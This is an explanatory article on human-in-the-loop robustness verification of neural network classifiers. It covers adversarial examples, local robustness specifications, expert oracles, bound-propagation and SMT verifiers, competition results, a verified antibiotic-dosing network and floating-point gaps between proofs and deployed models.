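# Human-in-the-Loop Verification of the Robustness of Learned Models

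## Why checking robustness needs a person

Human-in-the-loop verification of robustness is a way of testing and repairing machine-learned models. A program searches for changes to an input that should not affect the model's answer but do, and a person who knows the subject decides whether the new answer is wrong. Computers search well, but a person has to judge the results because nobody has managed to write down what the right answer is for most of the tasks given to learned models.

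### What a classifier learns

Most models in this field are classifiers, which take an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and return one label from a fixed set. Engineers train a classifier rather than write its rules. They choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, then run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the function's answers match most of the labels in a set of labelled examples. In a neural network, the function is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as the map $x \mapsto f(Ax + b)$, which multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights $A$, adds a vector of offsets $b$, and applies a fixed function $f$. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

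A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own label, and the border between regions is the decision boundary. Training determines the boundary near the examples. Elsewhere its position depends on accidents of the data and the training run, and reading the weights seldom reveals it. Bollig gives two tiny networks of identical shape. One computes exactly the larger of two numbers. The other has less tidy weights and returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to do roughly the same job, but it is hard to tell from the weights what it computes. Networks in practical use can have millions of weights.

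A classifier is usually judged by its accuracy on a test set, which is the share of labelled examples held back from training that it gets right. This is an average over the inputs someone happened to collect, so it can be high even when the worst case is very bad. For example, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that an ordinary network reaches 99% accuracy on unaltered images from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. When an attacker can shift every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same network's accuracy falls to 0%.

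Defences can make models more robust, but they tend to lower accuracy on untouched images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model correctly labels 93.6% of the untouched images and 75.28% of the attacked ones, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on untouched images. Large commercial models are also vulnerable. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) made subtle changes to pictures that led such models to describe a different scene in up to 97% of attempts.

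### Robustness as a formula

A model is robust if it gives acceptable answers across a stated range of changed inputs. Before a program can check this, someone has to write a specification that states precisely which inputs are covered and which outputs are acceptable for them. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and suspect that nobody can write a specification for some such tasks. Bollig makes the same point about cats and dogs, and adds that anyone who could define mathematically when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Seshia and colleagues prefer to specify the behaviour of the whole car, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This is often sensible, but such a rule contains nothing about the classifier, so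 testing the classifier by itself still requires some condition on its outputs, even a rough one.

Local robustness is the condition that most researchers settle for. Take a seed, which is an input with a correct label, and choose a measure of distance and a limit $\varepsilon$. The model $f$ is locally robust at the seed $x$ if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \le \varepsilon: \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

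*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this definition with a common choice of distance, the largest change to any single coordinate (for an image, any single pixel). A counterexample is an input $x'$ that breaks the condition. A verifier tries either to prove that no counterexample exists or to return one, but it may end undecided, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Adversarial search only looks for counterexamples, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

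The formula compares the model's answers at two points without using the correct label of $x'$. It therefore tests correctness only if the model is right about the seed and every input within $\varepsilon$ of the seed has the same correct label as the seed.

### A 3 that turns into a 5

Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image of a 3, and people read the result as a 5. Models trained to ignore changes of this kind still classified it as a 3, which satisfies the robustness formula but is wrong.

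The same paper introduces a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, a function that returns the true label of any input, or a "garbage" mark if the input has none. More loosely, an oracle is any person or thing assumed to give the correct label. For digits, that means people. An expert is a person who knows enough to act as the oracle for a given task. Almost any adult qualifies for digits, but far fewer do for chest X-rays. A classifier should satisfy $f(x') = \mathcal{O}(x')$. No program can evaluate $\mathcal{O}$, so researchers check the formula above instead. This substitution is harmless only if $\mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x)$ throughout the region.

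One team measured how often small changes to an image of a digit change which digit people see. A program altered 100 test images, one researcher altered 50 more by hand in an image editor, and 40 people labelled samples of the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones. The team then tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter its correct answer. On the automatic alterations, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and the people's labels 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, they matched the people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

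Training a model towards the formula can even make it worse by human standards. On digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time. A network trained to withstand changes of that size never did, although its accuracy under attack was 92% when measured against the original labels. This comparison rests on few images, since only the relabelled ones count, but other networks in the study that were trained for robustness also did worse than the ordinary one.

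Reducing $\varepsilon$ below 0.4 would solve only part of the problem. At 0.3, people still relabelled 21% of the automatic alterations, and every reduction excludes more harmless changes from the test. For example, sliding a digit sideways by a couple of pixels leaves it perfectly legible but turns many pixels from black to white, which is an enormous distance by this measure.

Better measures of distance may help a good deal in practice, but none of them removes the need for an oracle. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always places two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits is as hard as the original task of classifying them. With such a measure, one could store a single example of each digit and label every new image correctly by finding its nearest stored example.

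A program that looks for changed answers will never return the 3 that became a 5, because the model's answer did not change. Such errors stay hidden unless a person looks for them or questions the size of the region.

The formula also has the opposite fault of counting some answers as errors when they are not. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, about a tenth of the digit limit. The attack succeeded on 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled those images, and by the team's rule 727 of them no longer showed what the original label named. Some had become ambiguous. In 39% of the 727, the model and a majority of the people made the same "wrong" choice. Dropping the 727 from the benchmark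 raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact share is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, more than a quarter of this leading model's apparent failures were on images that the original labels no longer fit.

### The loop, step by step

In classical verification, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, a verifier receives a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the system satisfies the property, usually giving a counterexample if it doesn't. An engineer can then fix the bug. A learned model has no faulty line of code to fix, and the counterexample may not be a bug, so a person has to judge the counterexample before the model is retrained. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*, run this full cycle on networks that predict what a person working beside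 a robot will do next.

1. Someone states the property. The expert's part is to name the changes that should not matter and to estimate how far they can go before the right answer might change. A tilted 3 is still a 3. The path of a worker's wrist is less forgiving, because a slight change to it can mean a different intention. The expert also vouches for the labels of the seeds.
2. A program searches around the seeds for violations. This is mostly machine work, though people can join in, and the handmade digits above fooled far more readers than the automatic ones did.
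3. The expert labels the counterexamples. Suppose the seed is a 3 and the model now answers 8. If the altered image is still a 3, Liu and Liu call it a true adversary, and the model has made a real error. If the image has turned into a 5, it is a false adversary, but 8 is wrong all the same. Only if the model had answered 5 would the counterexample be a false alarm, meaning that an expert would accept the answer. And the expert may decide that the image no longer shows any digit.
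4. Engineers add the labelled inputs to the training data and retrain. The labels determine which way the decision boundary moves. An altered image that is still a 3 pushes the boundary away from the seed. One that has become a 5 helps to hold the boundary between the two digits, provided that it carries the label 5. With the label 3 it would drag the boundary into territory that belongs to the 5s.
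5. The search starts again, since retraining has moved the boundary and may have opened new gaps. By now the expert has seen a batch of counterexamples and can often tell whether the property itself was badly drawn. If half the altered 3s have turned into 5s, $\varepsilon$ is too large.

### Relatives in machine learning

This cycle belongs to the wider field of human-in-the-loop machine learning, whose aim, according to *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021), is to train an accurate model at minimum cost with the help of human knowledge. Approaches in the field differ mainly in who controls the learning process. In active learning, the algorithm keeps control and selects examples for people to label. Interactive machine learning lets people do more than label, for instance correct predictions or adjust inputs. Machine teaching gives the expert explicit control of the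 training, such as the order in which the model meets its tasks. *Interactive Training* (2025) makes these distinctions, citing a 2023 survey by Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues for active learning. The approaches can overlap in practice, and *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (2022) mentions a teaching system in which the teachers themselves use active learning to find good examples. The robustness loop is closest to active learning, but active learning usually selects from a pool of real, unlabelled examples, whereas here the program generates the inputs it asks about, so the expert may have to judge artificial images. Liu and Liu identify this variant as membership query synthesis.

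The word "loop" can wrongly suggest oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts the word for systems that learn from repeated human feedback, but points out that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. An expert who labels counterexamples improves the next version of a model, which is a different job from overseeing the current version's decisions.

### Safe guidance, and enough of it

Expert guidance is worth using only if it is safe, meaning that it does not leave the model worse than before. Liu and Liu warn that confusing true and false adversaries can harm training, and their method assumes that the expert knows the truth. Real experts are less reliable. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) observes that theoretical work on active learning treats the person as a source of true labels, while practical systems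 have to allow for mistakes. Mislabelling a counterexample probably does more harm than mislabelling an input in an ordinary data set, because counterexamples lie close to the decision boundary and because Liu and Liu start later searches from inputs the expert has labelled, so a wrong label can spread to its neighbours. When the model controls a machine, the guidance must also be physically safe, since a failed test can injure a worker nearby.

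Human guidance must also scale. In one of Liu and Liu's experiments, the program could search from up to 5,000 seeds in a single round. The 40 people in the digit study made 4,000 judgements in total to settle a few hundred images, and reading a digit takes only about a second and requires no training. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their method needs significantly more human effort than competing methods.

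The two demands conflict. The simplest way to save an expert's time is to skip counterexamples that lie very close to their seeds and copy the seed's label onto them, as Liu and Liu do below a set distance. This usually works for tiny changes. But it again uses distance in place of the oracle, and the threshold is only as good as someone's knowledge of how small a change can alter the correct label in that task, for example from a 3 to a 5.

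## What a verifier proves and what adversarial search finds

Verifiers and adversarial search both usually work with the margin, which is the score of the seed's label minus the highest score of any other label. The model assigns the seed's label wherever the margin is positive, so it is locally robust at a seed if the margin is positive throughout the region. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express local robustness this way in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*.

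### A network small enough to check by hand

Many of the networks that verifiers handle use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and the margin

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 0.5.$$

The seed is x = 1, where the margin is 0.5. Between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs zero and the margin is x − 0.5. Above 1, both ReLUs are active and the margin is x − 2(x − 1) − 0.5, or 1.5 − x. The margin therefore peaks at the seed and falls at the same rate on both sides, reaching zero at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, so the decision boundary is 0.5 from the seed.

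When ε = 0.4, x runs from 0.6 to 1.4. The smallest margin in this region is 0.1, at both ends, so the network is robust throughout it. A sketch is enough to show this for a network with two ReLUs, but one with thousands of ReLUs and inputs can't be sketched, so a verifier needs another method.

### Exact encodings

One way to verify the network is to translate it into constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. The linear parts translate directly, and each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases. For a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logic with arithmetic, y = ReLU(x − 1) becomes "either x ≥ 1 and y = x − 1, or x < 1 and y = 0". The first ReLU equals x because x is positive throughout the region. The solver then looks for a counterexample, which is an x between 0.6 and 1.4 with x − 2y − 0.5 ≤ 0. If the solver establishes that no such x exists, the network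 is robust. If one exists, the solver returns it.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge x-1, \quad y \le 0.4\,a, \quad y \le x-1+0.4\,(1-a).$$

Setting a = 1 forces y = x − 1, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver minimises x − 2y − 0.5 under these constraints and gets 0.1. The two 0.4s come from the range of x − 1 in this region, which is −0.4 to 0.4. A solver therefore needs bounds on the input of every ReLU before it starts, and tight bounds greatly reduce the computation.

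Bollig expresses the properties of ReLU networks in linear real arithmetic, a logic in which an algorithm can decide every statement, so a verifier can in principle always reach an answer. But each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Nobody expects a verifier to be fast on every network, partly because such a verifier would also solve 3-SAT fast, and no fast general method for 3-SAT is known. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set from this annual competition that shows the connection. Its designer turned random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

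### Bounds, and then branches

Bound propagation avoids the cases by computing a range for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. The crudest version uses plain intervals. In the worked network, ReLU(x) lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.4. Taking the worst of each gives

$$m \ge 0.6 - 2(0.4) - 0.5 = -0.7.$$

This bound is correct but inconclusive, because it combines the smallest possible x in one term with the largest possible x in the other, and no single input has both. A negative bound means only that the method could not rule out a counterexample, not that one exists.

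Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the region at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on. The margin is x − 0.5 on the left piece and 1.5 − x on the right. Both are at least 0.1, and the pieces cover the whole region, so the proof is complete. This works because the margin is linear on each piece and the verifier simplifies the formula before bounding it. Plain intervals on the right piece would still give a lower bound of 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3, because they treat the two occurrences of x as unrelated.

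Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Instead of a range, the verifier can trap each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. When z lies between −0.4 and 0.4, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.5z + 0.2. Substituting z = x − 1 gives

$$m \ge x - 2(0.5x - 0.3) - 0.5 = 0.1.$$

Here x cancels and the bound is exact, but this example is unusually easy. Each line leaves a gap between itself and the true ReLU. In a deep network, the gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so the final bound can be far below zero even when the network is robust.

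In the general procedure that Ren and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a queue of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It computes a lower bound on the margin for the first subproblem in the queue. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished. If it is negative, the verifier picks one ReLU and splits the subproblem in two, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. Each has a simpler function to bound, so the bounds usually improve. When the queue is empty, the property holds everywhere. If every ReLU in some subproblem has a fixed state and the bound is still negative, the property fails.

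The strongest tool of this type is α,β-CROWN, which is developed by a team led from the University of Illinois and won VNN-COMP in 2026. It runs the straight-line method above on graphics processors. Any slope α between 0 and 1 for the line below an undecided ReLU gives a valid bound, so the tool adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as high as possible. (In the worked network only the upper line matters, because the undecided ReLU enters with a minus sign.) The β part adds the conditions created by splitting, such as x ≥ 1, to the bound computation. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

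Much of the remaining effort goes into choosing which ReLU to split and how many subproblems to visit. Ren and colleagues found that the bound rarely falls as a verifier goes deeper along a path of splits. On four of their five networks, at least 97% of paths showed no fall at all, but on the fifth only 72% did. Their tool therefore jumps ahead several splits at a time, then searches back for the point where the bound turns positive. This cut average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

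A verifier run ends in a proof, a counterexample, or neither. Runs that end in neither have usually timed out. A timeout is no evidence that the model is fragile or robust, and it leaves an expert with nothing to judge. The engineer can allow more time, try a smaller region, or record the seed as unverified.

### Searching without proving

Adversarial search is faster than verification but cannot prove that a model is robust. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the region, computes the direction in which the margin falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and moves the point back to the edge if it has left the region. After a fixed number of steps, it starts again from another random point. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step, so the attack is practical on models far too large for a verifier.

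On the worked network with ε = 0.6, every run that starts away from the peak descends to a counterexample. With the seed at 1.1 and ε = 0.45, the attack can miss. The region now runs from 0.65 to 1.55, and the inputs from 1.5 upwards are counterexamples. A run that starts at 0.9 goes left, because the margin falls in that direction, and stops at 0.65 with a margin of 0.15. A run that started to the right of the peak would have found the error. A real network has many such peaks, which is why attackers restart so often. The α,β-CROWN team used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts per image to prepare one VNN-COMP test set.

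Test generators don't need gradients. Some mutate known inputs, run the model on them and check the property each time, which software testers call fuzzing. SobolBox, which Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar entered in the competition, spreads sample points evenly through the region and then refines the most promising ones with general-purpose optimisers. Automated red-teaming of language models is a related method with the same limit, since finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

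Despite that limit, SobolBox reports a property as true when its sampled outputs stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Two of its answers on a set of image-generating networks drew penalties.

Ladner and colleagues compare α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack, then tries straight-line bounds, and never splits. On the 3,373 problems of the competition's main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. A simple attack therefore finds most of the known counterexamples, and the more complex methods help mainly with proofs. The exception is a test set in which the designers hid counterexamples where gradient attacks tend not to go. There α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none. It is unknown how many ordinary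 trained models contain such hidden errors, and a gradient attack can't be used to find out.

### The closest counterexample and the worst one

A region can contain many counterexamples, and which one the program returns affects what the expert has to judge. In the worked network with ε = 0.8, the region runs from 0.2 to 1.8. The closest counterexamples are at 0.5 and 1.5, where the margin has just reached zero. The loss is greatest where the margin is lowest, which is −0.3 at the edges of the region. Gradient attacks search for the greatest loss. An SMT solver can return any input that satisfies the query, which may be neither the closest counterexample nor the one with the greatest loss.

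Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, define local robustness by the size of the smallest input change that alters the prediction. A verifier can narrow down this distance by repeating its query at different values. If it proves robustness at 0.4 and finds a counterexample at 0.8, the distance lies between the two, and a counterexample at 0.6 would narrow that range. Each query is a full verification run, so finding the distance takes a lot of computation, and a single timeout can leave the range wide.

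The closest counterexample is usually the better one to show a human judge. It differs least from the seed, so the seed's label is more likely to still be correct. If the expert agrees that it is, they have confirmed an error at the smallest change that produces one. The input of greatest loss tends to sit at the limit of the permitted change, where the change is most likely to have turned a 3 into a 5. But the model's top two scores are nearly tied at the closest counterexample, so a rounding difference between two computers may change its prediction. An input slightly past the decision boundary gives a failure that reproduces more reliably.

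### What current tools can settle

In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It left 208 undecided and received a penalty on one. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 with no penalties. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The success rate depends heavily on which problems the organisers include, so the results for individual test sets are more informative.

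| Test set | Weights per network | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
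| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of whether it can be verified. The tool proved every property it was given for a network with 138 million weights, though some of those properties let only a single pixel change. It failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Those transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the permitted change is 1/255 per pixel. Commercial language and vision models are far beyond what the tool can verify. Verification has become faster, however. Some properties of the collision-avoidance networks originally took days to check or never finished, and all 186 now take less than two minutes each.

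The proposers of several test sets removed the easy problems beforehand, so the rates understate how well the tools do on an ordinary batch of seeds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used a fairer sample. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The classifiers were trained to make proofs easier, but 2,994 of the 60,000 runs still timed out.

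The timeouts, about 5% of cases, are concentrated in certain networks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the verifier proved a standard network right on 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version, it proved the network right on 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so even after up to 1,000 seconds on each of 20,000 images, it is unclear which network is more robust.

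The competition can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may have a better method, or it may have a bug, and it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The vision transformer problems may not settle the question, because their proposers had already removed nearly every image with a known counterexample and warn that the set may not expose unsound tools.

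### Rules that an expert can write

A ball around a seed is the easiest region to specify, but an expert would rarely choose it. Grese and Pasareanu describe several alternatives. Targeted robustness rules out one particular mistake. For a model that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast, the expert might tolerate confusion between neighbouring classes but not between "fast" and "slow". A sensitivity check varies one input at a time, with separate limits on increases and decreases. A tool called DeepSafe groups examples that share a label and verifies a region around the centre of each group. This covers more of the input space than seed-by-seed checks, but it assumes that every point in the region should have the same label as the examples in it.

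Ladner and colleagues also describe a network, contributed by Collins Aerospace, that predicts how much working life an aircraft component has left. Its rules limit how the prediction may change as the sensor readings shift and set the range it must stay in under given conditions. The chatbot test set defines a box around the numerical encodings of several rewordings of a sentence and requires the same answer throughout the box. A counterexample in the box is a list of 30 numbers that may not encode any sentence, so an expert may have nothing to read.

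Tools in the competition take properties in a common format, VNN-LIB, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes as the field's formal specification language. Its constraints apply to the raw numbers that enter and leave the network, so few doctors or engineers would want to write in it. Vehicle, a higher-level language, lets people write rules in the units of the problem.

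*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle on a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

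Expert knowledge is needed to set the limit, to define which patients the rule covers, and to model what the body does with the drug. Here the rule covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C and a white cell count between 7,500 and 20,000 per microlitre. The research team did all of this itself, but in a hospital it would be the job of a clinician or a pharmacist.

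The body model is a standard one that treats the patient as a single well-mixed volume. After a dose D the concentration at time t is

$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right),$$

where k_a is the rate of absorption, k_e the rate of elimination and V_d the volume. The curve rises to a peak and then declines. No network verifier can reason about this curve over unlimited time, so the team looked for a simpler condition on the network that would be enough. Let P be the peak concentration that one unit of the drug produces in a given patient. If the current concentration is c and the network f returns the dose f(c), the condition is

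$$c + P\,f(c) \le C_{safe} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{safe}.$$

In other words, the total would stay under the limit at the new dose's peak even if none of the drug already present wore off. P is a fixed number for each patient, so the condition is linear in the network's output and a verifier can check it.

Vehicle converts the rule's clinical ranges into the scaled numbers that the network was trained on and produces queries for Marabou, an SMT-based verifier. It also exports the rule to Rocq, a proof assistant, which checks every step of a proof written by people. The network itself stays outside Rocq because even writing a network down inside a proof assistant may crash it (Daggitt, 2026). The team used Rocq to prove that the condition is sufficient, by induction on the number of doses. By the time a new dose is due, the earlier ones have passed their peak,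 so what remains of them can only decline. The condition ensures that the new dose fits under the limit, and the same argument applies to every later dose.

Compilation changed the rule slightly. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so the team had to require that the network's dose is always a little above zero. But any dose is too much for a patient who is exactly at the limit, so the specification has a separate clause for concentrations within 1% of the limit, where the dose must be smaller than a tiny threshold that counts as zero. An expert who approved the original rule may want to know about this change.

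The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in the export would invalidate the conclusion. The constants k_a, k_e and V_d must be correct for the patient, and the guarantee does not cover a patient with a temperature of 40.5 °C. The total in the theorem includes only the doses the network gives. It omits any drug that was in the blood before treatment, although that drug affects the first dose. The argument could probably be extended to cover this leftover drug, since it also declines.

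The rule also forbids only overdosing, so a network that gave almost no drug to anyone would pass. The team used simulated patients and did not evaluate how well the network treated them. The body model describes a drug taken by mouth, but for the severe infections that motivate the study, hospitals give vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. A pharmacist would notice this error on a first reading, but proof checking would not reveal it. The study is a good demonstration of how to join the two kinds of proof and of why an expert should check the premises.

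### From the proof to the deployed network

Even a correct proof with sound premises may be about a slightly different network from the one in use. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers, whose limited precision means that each operation may round its result. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can exploit this difference to fool a verifier, and cites a 2025 paper by Szász and colleagues for the version of the problem caused by the order of operations in deployment.

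A small sum shows how order can matter. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Suppose that a network's margin is

$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216 - 0.5.$$

In exact arithmetic the sum is 0.5 and the label holds. A computer that cancels the two large numbers first also gets 0.5, but one that adds from left to right loses the 1 and gets −0.5, which changes the label. Graphics processors add long sums in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware and the software library, so a model may pass verification and behave differently on the customer's machine. Training probably wouldn't produce such a sum by accident, but the model's supplier could insert one.

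For most trained networks a safety margin is probably enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the rounding error that can build up across layers, and if the exact margin is larger than this bound, the computed answer is the same in any order of summation. In the worked network with ε = 0.4, the exact margin is at least 0.1 and the rounding error is around a millionth, so the proof also holds for the computed network. It would not for an ε within a millionth of 0.5. In deep networks the bound grows and may become too loose to be useful.

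The same team proves a stronger result for networks whose weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. If the terms in every sum stay small enough, every partial sum is exact whatever the order of addition, and testing all the inputs on the machine's actual arithmetic amounts to a proof. They certified 12 of 15 networks either this way or with the error bound. But a language model had written those weights from a specification, and ordinary training does not produce weights like that. The guarantee also depends on the number format. One of the networks, which measures distances in mazes, is exact for more than a million steps in 32-bit arithmetic but goes wrong at step 684 in 16-bit, which engineers often switch to for speed.

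Another approach is to verify the program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot certify that this code is free of faults. It provides 912 test problems in C, with networks of up to 170,000 weights, for tools that can analyze floating-point rounding directly.

The verifier itself may have bugs, so it helps if its proofs come with certificates that can be checked independently. On the right-hand piece of the worked network, a counterexample would need both x ≥ 1.5 and x ≤ 1.4. Adding the two inequalities gives 1.5 ≤ 1.4, which is false, and anyone can confirm that without trusting the program that found it. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about contradictory inequalities, to build a checker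 for certificates from network verifiers, and they prove that the checker is sound. VNN-COMP's organisers hope to require such certificates eventually, but for now they accept claimed proofs without them.

Counterexamples are much easier to confirm, because anyone can run the model on them. Since 2026 the competition has rerun each one on a fixed version of standard software and required the input to lie strictly inside the region. Earlier rounds allowed a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues concede that cases extremely close to the boundary may still depend on numerical details. This suggests adding a quick check to the loop by rerunning every counterexample on the deployed model, in its own number format and on its own hardware, before an expert spends time on it.

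## Deciding whether a counterexample is a real error

Rerunning a counterexample on the deployed model removes false reports, so experts don't end up judging a verifier's mistakes. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports that several verifiers returned counterexamples even for networks built to be provably robust. Some of these false reports came from regions where ε was 0.999 times the exact distance to the decision boundary.

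A rerun confirms which inputs change the model's answer. Whether the new answer is wrong depends on what the altered input shows, which the oracle must judge.

### Sets of acceptable labels

So far the oracle has returned either one label or a mark for garbage, but some inputs could reasonably have more than one label. For example, a hastily written 4 can look so much like a 9 that a sensible reader would not want to choose between them. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), therefore let the oracle return the set $\mathcal{O}(x')$ of labels that an expert would accept for $x'$. A counterexample is a real error if $f(x') \notin \mathcal{O}(x')$ and a false alarm if $f(x') \in \mathcal{O}(x')$.

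One seed is a 0 from MNIST that also looks like a 6, so its set of acceptable labels is {0, 6}. The verifier α,β-CROWN found a nearby image that the network classifies as a 6. This violates local robustness, but an expert would accept the label.

Suppose the seed image is a 3 and the model classifies the changed image as an 8. Whether this is a real error depends on which labels the expert accepts.

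| Labels the expert accepts | Does 3 still fit? | Does 8 fit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | Yes | No | True adversary, real error |
| 5 only | No | No | False adversary, but still a real error |
| 8 only | No | Yes | False adversary, false alarm |
| 3 or 8 | Yes | Yes | False alarm, although the seed's label still fits |
| None | No | No | No answer would have been right |

A counterexample is a false adversary if the seed's label is no longer correct for the changed image, and a false alarm if the model's answer is correct. With two classes, the two terms cover the same counterexamples as long as each image has only one correct label. Suppose every X-ray either shows a fracture or doesn't, and the model switches from "fracture" to "no fracture" on a changed image. The model is right exactly when the correct answer has also changed, because it can only have changed to "no fracture".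 With ten digits, a counterexample can be one without being the other, as in the second row of the table. The same can happen with two classes if some images are ambiguous, since an expert may accept both answers.

A plausible output is also not always an acceptable one. A radiologist may think a faint line could be either a fracture or a blood vessel and still insist that the model report a fracture, because missing one does more harm than taking a second X-ray. The studies below can treat plausible and acceptable as the same because a misread MNIST digit hurts nobody, but a hospital could not.

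Afzal and colleagues require at least one label in every set, so their definition doesn't cover the last row of the table, an image that shows no digit. A classifier that must return one of ten digits can't get such an image right. It seems best to treat the image as outside the specification, and to consider letting the model decline to answer if many such images turn up.

### How often the alarm is false

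Afzal and colleagues measured the rate of false alarms by running α,β-CROWN on six networks from past verification competitions, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The three MNIST networks were small and had no robustness training. The team tested them with pixel changes of up to 0.03 and up to 0.05. The three CIFAR-10 networks had robustness training, and the team tested them with changes of up to 0.03. The verifier returned 5,551 counterexamples, far more than the team wanted to review.

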